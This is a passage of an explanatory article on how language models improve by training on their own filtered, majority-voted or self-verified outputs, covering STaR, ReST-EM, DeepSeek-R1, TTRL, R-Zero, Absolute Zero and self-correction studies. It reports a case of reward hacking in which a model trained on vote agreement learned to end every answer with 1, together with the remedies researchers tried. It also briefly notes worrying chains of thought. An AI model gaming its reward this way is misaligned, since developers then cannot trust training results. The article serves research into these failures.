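The ReST-EM method leaves out STaR's hints and takes more samples. PaLM 2 generated 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems from the APPS dataset. The filter checked the maths answers against a key and ran the programs on test cases. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Like STaR, ReST-EM restarts from the original model in each round. Continuing from the previous round's model gave similar results on APPS but much worse results on HumanEval, a different coding test.

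Fine-tuning on the model's solutions clearly beat fine-tuning on human ones, especially for PaLM 2-L, the largest version. That comparison favoured the model because it supplied up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data usually had one. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one solution per problem, using about 5,000 MATH problems that PaLM 2 had solved at least once, and the model's solutions still did better.

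This is good evidence for the optimistic case in a domain with an answer key. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself. The smaller PaLM 2-S also learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from human solutions or its own.

The gains came mostly from the first round. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, about six points above its starting accuracy. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so the extra rounds still helped. On APPS, which has less than a third as many training problems as MATH, the second round made the model worse on new problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising in both cases, so the model was probably overfitting.

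These differences between rounds are small, and a single training run can be misleading. In another experiment in the paper, training on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than training on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to chance. Repeating the runs would have cost too much.

The training does not seem to have narrowed PaLM 2-L's abilities. Singh and colleagues found no major loss on 23 varied reasoning tasks. Given many attempts at each problem, the trained model was still more likely than the original to solve it at least once. With the most common of 64 answers used as the final answer, the trained model scored 48.8% on MATH, compared with 44.0% for the original.

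### Rejection sampling in DeepSeek-R1

Rejection sampling means sampling several answers and keeping only those that pass a check. DeepSeek used it twice in building R1, but most of the improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model made 16 attempts. In maths, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, and a separate reward encouraged the right format. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

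$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets $A_i \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$ (ignoring the format reward). Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely, so the model learns from its failures too, which STaR discards. But if all 16 attempts fail, none stands out and the group teaches nothing about correctness, much as in STaR without hints.

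R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To build the more polished R1, DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Another DeepSeek model, V3, rewrote them, and people checked the results. These solutions became the few thousand seed examples.

After more reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled again. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a filter that removed wrong answers and chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, leaving the 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek then restarted from the base model, as in STaR, and fine-tuned it on these and the 200,000 other samples. The table compares the model that generated the reasoning samples with the one trained on the mixture.

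| Test | Model that wrote the samples | Model trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths, %) | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| MATH-500 (maths, %) | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 25.6 | 44.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, % preferred) | 55.8 | 62.1 |

The fine-tuned model kept the reasoning ability and improved in other areas, which DeepSeek attributes to the added general and software engineering data. The filtered samples mainly carried over the gains from reinforcement learning, whereas in STaR all of the improvement came from training on filtered samples.

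Other developers have used similar methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the training of Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B mirrored R1's. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots, also describes a stage of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

*Never Stop Thinking* (September 2026) describes a smaller example that is closer to the original loop. Its agent speaks while it works. An earlier stage of training had used the agent's own runs without checking them, and 39% of those runs were wrong. The researchers then sampled four new runs per task and kept only those that passed automatic checks, which included reaching the right answer, staying within a limit on speech, and not reasoning aloud to the user. They used no teacher or model judge. On 200 test scenarios, a second round raised some scores and lowered others,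 for example from 72.0 to 70.0, with error margins of about six points either way. As with ReST-EM, it is hard to show that another round helps.

All these systems depend on having answers to check against. About half of R1's 800,000 samples were maths and a quarter were code, while science and logic together made up less than 3%. Where no ready-made check existed, DeepSeek sometimes built one with a model's help. For some questions, V3 judged whether a response was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. For about 7,600 programming problems, an older DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct programs failed, then selected tests that caught known faulty programs.

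DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning altogether, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

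## Training on the majority answer

When there is no answer key, the model's most common answer can take its place. On the apple problem, the model's four attempts gave 9, 9, 29 and 9. The vote picks 9 and keeps the same three solutions that the answer key would have kept, including the one with nonsense reasoning. Voting requires no people or second model, and it works on any question with a short final answer. However, the majority answer can be wrong, and nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake.

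### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used voting to improve a model's answers without training it. They gave each model a few hand-written worked examples, sampled 40 chains of thought per question, and took the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency. Papers usually describe it as a majority vote, although the winning answer needs only the most votes, not more than half.

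The baseline was a single chain of thought, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one chain and with a majority vote.

| Model | GSM8K | StrategyQA (yes or no) | Joining the last letters of four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion weights) | 4.1 → 7.3 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 → 27.7 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
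| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 → 74.4 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 65.8 → 70.8 |
| Codex | 60.1 → 78.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 70.4 → 73.4 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they take different routes, while mistakes lead to different answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM gave to the whole chain. On GSM8K, weighted voting with a correction for length scored 74.1%, and counting every vote equally scored 74.4%. PaLM gave nearly the same probability to its right and wrong chains, so the weights added little to the vote count.

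### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that the model picks the right one with probability $p$ each time. The chance that at least three of five independent samples are right is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With five independent samples, a model that is right 60% of the time produces a correct majority 68% of the time, while one that is right 40% of the time does so only 32% of the time. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Adding samples makes the model's most likely answer more certain to win the vote, whether or not it is correct.

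This arithmetic applies to each question separately, so a model's average accuracy may not show the effect of voting. Suppose $p = 0.6$ for half the questions in a test and $p = 0.4$ for the other half. One sample per question is right 50% of the time on average. The majority vote is right on 68% of the first half and 32% of the second, which also averages 50%.

Voting works better on open-ended numerical questions. If the model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only about 10% of the votes, so the right answer will usually win. This probably helps explain why PaLM gained 18 points on GSM8K and only 6 on StrategyQA. But if the model misreads the chef's potato problem the same way nearly every time, the same wrong cooking time will win by a large majority.

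Training on the vote makes these tendencies stronger. If each round made a single answer as reliable as the previous round's vote of five, accuracy on a question that starts at 60% would rise to 68%, 81% and 95% over three rounds, while accuracy on one that starts at 40% would fall to 32%, 19% and 5%. In the test with half of each, average accuracy would stay at 50%, but the model would end up giving its most common answer to each question about 95% of the time. Real training is messier, but the example shows that agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy.

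### One round of training on votes

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, fine-tuned PaLM on its own majority-vote rationales. STaR had needed a known answer for every training question, while this method used only the questions. It has four steps:

1. Sample. PaLM sees a few human-written worked examples and writes 32 chains of thought for each training question.
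2. Vote. The commonest final answer becomes the label.
3. Keep. Every chain that reaches that answer becomes a rationale. In one example, a family's restaurant bill with a 20% tip comes to $108 in two chains and $96 in another, which has left out the appetiser. The two that reach $108 survive.
4. Train. Each rationale goes into the training set in four formats, with and without worked examples in the input, and with and without the reasoning in the output. The variety is meant to stop PaLM from overfitting to one style of prompt.

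The method sets no minimum number of votes, but it gives more weight to answers with more votes. If all 32 sampled answers to a question agree, the question supplies 32 rationales, while a question whose most common answer got 8 votes supplies 8. On the GSM8K training questions, answers with more votes were more often right, so wrong labels made up a smaller share of the training set than they would have with one rationale per question.

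Huang and colleagues tested PaLM before and after training, both with a single chain of thought and with a majority vote over several. DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic, OpenBookQA and ARC test school science, and the ANLI sets test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

| Test | One answer, before | One answer, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
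| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC (harder set) | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

The main result, a rise from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, compares voting before and after training. Single-answer accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching voting without training. Most of that single-answer gain therefore came from building the benefit of voting into the weights, much as context distillation does with the benefit of a prompt. The further gain from voting after training is more impressive because it suggests that the model learned something that applied to new questions.

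Much of the benefit came from training on the reasoning as well as the answers. Training PaLM only on the majority answers raised its single-answer accuracy on GSM8K by 5 points, to 61.6%, compared with 17 points for the full mixture, which included the chains of thought.

The researchers also trained one model on questions from all six datasets and tested it on other datasets. Accuracy rose on all of them, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQuA and from 75.3% to 77.8% on StrategyQA. This is fairly good evidence that PaLM had learned more than the style of the training questions.

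People had written those questions. In another experiment, PaLM used 10 real GSM8K questions as examples to write many new ones, and kept those on which its answers largely agreed. Training on these raised single-answer accuracy to 66.2%, a gain more than half as large as the one from training on real questions.

UL2, a much weaker model, gained little. Its accuracy with voting rose from 6.4% to 7.9% on GSM8K and fell from 54.9% to 54.7% on ARC. As with STaR, the model must already be reasonably good at the task for the method to work. Huang and colleagues did not train a version of PaLM on rationales filtered by the answer key, so their results don't show how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy. They also ran only one round of training.

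### Agreement as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested both of these in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They used reinforcement learning, with new votes at every step, and compared the result with the same training on true answers. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba maths model with 7 billion weights.

For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. As in the training of R1-Zero, the program compares each solution's reward with the rewards of the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all 32 answers agree. It therefore learns only from problems on which its answers differ, where the most common answer is also least reliable.

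Early results from training on the majority answer were very good. The researchers trained separate models on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems and 17,398 mostly competition-level problems from a collection called DAPO. They tested each model on three other sets of competition problems. At its best, majority voting roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, it matched the best results from training on true answers.

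With DAPO, accuracy rose as fast as it did with true answers for the first 400 to 600 steps, peaking at about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, just as the reward shot up. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model was answering every question with a few unrelated words or symbols followed by the number 1. For example, when asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then a boxed 1.

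This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If every solution to every problem ends in 1, every vote is unanimous and every solution earns the maximum reward. Solving every problem correctly would earn the same reward but is far harder to learn.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stop early. They held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. This brings back an answer key, though a small one.
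- Fix the labels. The original model voted once on every problem, and those votes stayed in place throughout training. Answering 1 every time then earns a reward only where the stored label happens to be 1. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best that fresh votes had achieved.
- Use easier problems. They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model agreed with itself most, which needs no answer key. The model made three passes through these problems without collapsing, and did about as well as a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO.

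The success of fixed labels casts doubt on the idea that the model needs to keep updating its own labels as it improves. Here the updates added little accuracy and made the collapse possible. Using easier problems may only have delayed collapse. Average rewards on them quickly settled around 0.9, so the model could gain little more reward by agreeing with the majority answer, and the researchers warn that longer training could still lead to collapse.

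Like the first model, Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed when trained on all of DAPO but stayed stable on the easiest third. The collapse is therefore not unique to the first model, although both come from the same developer.

### Training on the test questions

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on the questions it has to answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the answers from four tests and trained separate models on each, labeling each question with the most common answer among 64 samples. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

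| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning mode off) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

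The gains are large in maths and small on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. This may be because multiple-choice questions have only a few possible wrong answers, so the models' errors are more likely to agree and win the vote. The models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge.

Training on a test's questions is in a sense cheating, but the model isn't given the correct answers. A Qwen model trained on one of the tests also improved on the others. On MATH-500, training on the majority answers worked nearly as well as training on the same questions with the true answers.

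Some of this improvement may not come from better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on each level. On the easiest problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The untrained model had done worse on these problems than on those two levels harder, where it scored 36.3%. This is probably because it often kept generating text until it hit the 3,072-token limit or failed to give its answer in a readable form, not because the easiest problems were harder for it.

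Some of the gain must then come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. Training on true answers would teach this just as well as training on majority votes, so the similar results from the two methods are weaker evidence for voting than they seem. The same doubt applies to Shafayat and colleagues' early gains, since some of their untrained model's answers also broke off at the token limit. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose by only 17 points.

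Zuo and colleagues also asked why voting worked on AIME, where the most common answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start of training. They attribute this to what they call a "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong label still produces correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 3 and eight attempts give 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The vote wrongly picks 2, but the five attempts with other answers are also wrong and correctly get a reward of 0, so five of the eight rewards are correct. In the AIME experiment, 92% of the rewards were correct.

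That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because training in the example reinforces only the three wrong 2s. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with 12.9% accuracy on AIME, so a reward of 0 for every attempt would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The better explanation is probably that training helped on the problems where the vote was right, and that the wrong votes did limited damage because the model's wrong answers were so varied that its most common answer got only 16.6% of the votes.

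The trained models also beat the original model's majority vote, by more than 20 points in one experiment on AMC. Shafayat and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared majority voting before and after training on the test questions. They saw no collapse on AIME 2024 and suggest that its 30 problems are too few to cause one. The model soon settles on an answer to each problem, the votes become unanimous, and learning stops.

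### Questions the model invents

*TTRL* and Shafayat and colleagues' method both start from questions people wrote. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed these as well in *R-Zero*. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained each in turn.

The Challenger's reward depends on how much the Solver disagrees with itself. The Solver answers each question 10 times, and $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the commonest one. The Challenger gets

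$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble one another. A 5-to-5 split between the commonest answer and the rest earns 1, and full agreement earns 0. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the filter keeps those on which between 3 and 7 of the Solver's 10 answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions with its own commonest answers as labels.

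The filter is meant to remove easy questions and badly posed ones. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 26.3% on tests of general reasoning before any training, 26.7% after training without the filter, and 31.2% after training with it.

Even so, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, judged against a stronger model such as GPT-4, according to the news site VentureBeat. This is hard to avoid, because the Challenger's reward favours questions that split the Solver's vote. As the questions get harder, the Solver can learn more from a correct label, but the majority answer is less likely to be correct.

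Average accuracy on seven maths tests followed a similar course. The table gives the percentages for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model size | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the larger model took longer to decline. No model fell to its starting performance, so this failure is milder than the collapse on DAPO. Worsening labels are an obvious possible cause, though a loss of variety in the questions could also contribute.

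### Checking answers by running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also had a model write its own questions, but they found the answers by running code instead of taking a vote. The same model proposes small programming tasks and solves them. For example, it might write a program that sorts a list and drops the first item, with 3, 1, 2 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 2, 3. In one type of task, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In others, it has to work out a missing input or a missing program. Python also checks the model's answers.

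The reward for proposing a task is 0 if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise it is $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875. Python supplies the correct answer even when the model rarely finds it. R-Zero could not safely reward such a hard question so highly, because the model's most common answer would often be wrong.

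Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero raised the average coding and maths scores of Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The models improved at maths despite training only on code. The 7-billion-weight coding model gained 15.2 points in maths, and an ordinary model of the same size gained 10.9. Absolute Zero's combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on human-curated problems.

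Huang, Yu and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero on four models. OctoThinker is a series based on Llama.

| Model | Maths: before | Maths: Absolute Zero | Maths: R-Zero | General: before | General: Absolute Zero | General: R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
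| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 23.0 |

(*R-Zero* gives the 4-billion-weight model's average after three rounds as 49.1 in one place and 49.9 in another, a reminder not to read much into small gaps.)

R-Zero did better in maths than Absolute Zero on all four models, despite its faulty labels. It had an advantage, since it trained on maths questions and Absolute Zero trained on code. The comparison suggests that, over three rounds, training on relevant questions with many wrong labels can work better than training on less relevant ones with reliable labels. It doesn't show which method would do better with longer training.

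Like an answer key, Python checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, and they call for more research on the safety of this kind of training.

### Attempts to make voting stable

Much of the research in 2026 has tried to keep the benefits of voting without the collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems where the most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. When a wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards it and makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper proposes checking solutions with an outside tool and giving more weight to the votes of those that pass. This method falls between R-Zero's approach and Absolute Zero's.

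Taking more votes per question would be an easier remedy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 16, 32 and 64 samples per question on AMC with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, and training was steadier with more samples. But when a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size trained on AIME 2025, its labels were almost all wrong from the start. The share of votes for the most common answer rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. This matches the voting arithmetic for questions on which the model favours a wrong answer.

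This result also casts doubt on Shafayat and colleagues' suggestion that small test sets are safe. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 each have 30 problems. The stronger 7-billion-weight maths model survived training on one, while the weaker model failed on the other, so the accuracy of the first votes probably matters more than the number of questions.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that several earlier remedies, including outside tools, confidence-weighted votes and training that accounts for difficulty, treat wrong labels as a fixed feature of the data, when the labels can get worse during training. A question that passes a confidence check at the start may therefore need checking again later. The easy third of DAPO, for instance, was easy for the original model, and the selection was not updated with new votes.

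*MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most of these methods still rely on how often an answer appears, and that this causes a problem even when the winning answer is correct, because some questions have several right answers. If a puzzle asks for any number divisible by both 4 and 6, then 12, 24 and 36 are all right, but a vote rewards only the most common one and trains the model away from the others.

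*J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a Judge, to the Challenger and the Solver. In principle, a judge could accept all three numbers, and could reject a popular but wrong answer. This depends on whether a model can recognise a correct answer that it would not usually give.

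## When a model can usefully check its own work

A judge can make many mistakes and still improve the training data. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a maths problem and 40 are right. The judge, which may be the same model, passes 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right.

On a harder problem, only 10 of the 100 answers are right. The judge again passes 80% of the right answers, but the mistakes are subtler, so it also passes 60% of the wrong ones. It keeps 8 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so only 13% of the answers it keeps are right.

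In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge passes a share $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, then the share $q$ of the kept set that is right satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

So the judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$, which is about 2.7 on the first problem and 1.3 on the second. A judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often doesn't change the odds, however strict it is. If the model is very weak, most of the kept answers may be wrong even with a good judge. If the judge had been as accurate on the second problem, which was harder, as it was on the first, 77% of the kept answers would still have been wrong.

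### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much models gain from scoring their own answers in the usual loop of generating, filtering and training.

Let $u(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of a model $f$ is

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[u(x,y)]$$

which is the average over questions and over the answers that the model gives to each. A verifier $g$ gives every answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. The reweighted answers follow

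$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\; w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

With a plain filter, $w$ is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The gap is 24 points in the first example above and about 3 in the second.

The formula reweights the answers to each question separately, so discarding hard questions doesn't increase the gap. Discarding them would only make the kept set look better without improving any answer. The gap also leaves out the training step, so it measures the model's judgement without including gains from learning the expected answer format.

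Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement and averages the results over questions. The relative gap is 40% in the first example (24 points out of a possible 60) and about 3% in the second.

They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. One kind of judgement was a one-word verdict, scored by how much more likely the model was to output "Correct" than "Incorrect". Another was a brief justification followed by a mark out of 10. They used the answer key only to measure the gap. The table shows the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K.

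| Model size (billion weights) | Accuracy (%) | Gap, one-word verdict (points) | Gap, reasoned mark (points) | Relative gap, reasoned mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The relative gap generally rises with the computing power spent on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of percentage points to the gap. They call the rise monotonic, although the gap dips here for the model with 7 billion weights. The plain gap shows no such trend, because larger models make fewer mistakes that could be removed.

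The relative gap may also make large models look better than they are. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time and then filters out the remaining wrong answers, that question counts as a 100% improvement. The trend disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5, so it may not hold for models that developers have already fine-tuned.

Scores that the models gave after reasoning produced small but fairly dependable gains. The scoring was generous, with 10 out of 10 the most common score. One-word verdicts sometimes produced much larger gains and sometimes made results worse. The 14-billion-parameter model rated its wrong answers higher than its correct ones.

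Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, but their results are mixed. With one-word verdicts, the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 3.8 points at one threshold and lost 6.6 at a stricter one. Choosing a good threshold takes at least a few known answers, so this kind of self-improvement may still need a small answer key.

Keeping only answers that passed three of its own checks gave the 7-billion-weight Qwen-2 model a gap of 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single check. Larger judges also produced larger gaps, but answers from larger generators were harder to judge because their mistakes were less obvious.

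### Checking a proof and checking a fact

People often say that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true of sudoku. A four-by-four solution is right if every row, column and two-by-two block contains the numbers 1 to 4, which a few lines of code can check.

Most of the models still gained almost nothing from judging their own sudoku solutions. The main exception was Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights, which went from solving 8.8% of the puzzles to 25.8% when it used its own judgement. The 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 did slightly worse with their own judgement than without it. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of marked maths in their training data but little marked sudoku. A particular model can be unable to check its answers even when the task is easy to check in principle.

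Factual answers are harder to check than proofs or programs. A reader can check a proof step by step or run a program on test cases, but nothing in the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" shows that it is true. Without a reference book, a judge has to rely on memory, and a model judging itself relies on the same memory that produced the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% correctly, but filtering the answers by the models' own one-word verdicts changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size.

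Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by fine-tuning eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to recall the invented facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

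The researchers then changed the answers and continued training. The models switched to giving the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. A model that selects training data could therefore let through outdated statements that it would no longer write itself.

Frontier models showed a similar gap. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted right ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

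That would be a far larger gain than Song and colleagues found on trivia, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. The researchers supplied the wrong scores in the basketball test. A model usually finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern with weekly music charts, where models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top 10. The paper did not test whether filtering improves a model's own factual answers. More reasoning made little difference to either recall or overall checking accuracy, which makes sense if the models don't remember the facts.

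### Asking a model to correct itself

A judge can also send an answer back for revision. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this, but their experiments used the answer key to stop revising as soon as the answer was right. The table gives accuracy with and without the answer key.

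| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights), GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |

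Stopping a model once it reaches the right answer gives it a lot of information. On CommonsenseQA, a model that is told its answer is wrong and makes two more random guesses among the four untried options will be right half the time. Such guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

Poor judgement alone cannot explain why GPT-3.5 did so badly without the answer key. If it had replaced each rejected answer with a fresh attempt at the original question, accuracy would have stayed at about 75.8% even with answers rejected at random. Accuracy would have been at least 57% even if the model had rejected every right answer and accepted every wrong one. The revised answers must therefore have been worse than the first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model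 to look for problems can push it towards one of them.

In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a FLAN-T5 model, an early Google model that follows instructions, judged its own answer and made a fresh attempt if it thought the answer was wrong. Accuracy rose on 11 of 12 reasoning tasks, though by as little as 0.2 points. Pang and colleagues then used the original model's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, and report a 5.6% gain in accuracy on reasoning tasks.

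Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions. With nine responses in total, the debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple vote among nine answers reached 88.2%. So most of the benefit of debate probably came from having several attempts rather than from the criticism.

### Models trained to reason

Newer reasoning models check their work without being asked. They often reach an answer, write "Wait" and go over the problem again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined about 27,000 maths solutions by eight such models, including DeepSeek-R1. They marked every point where a model reached a possible answer and compared each answer with the one before.

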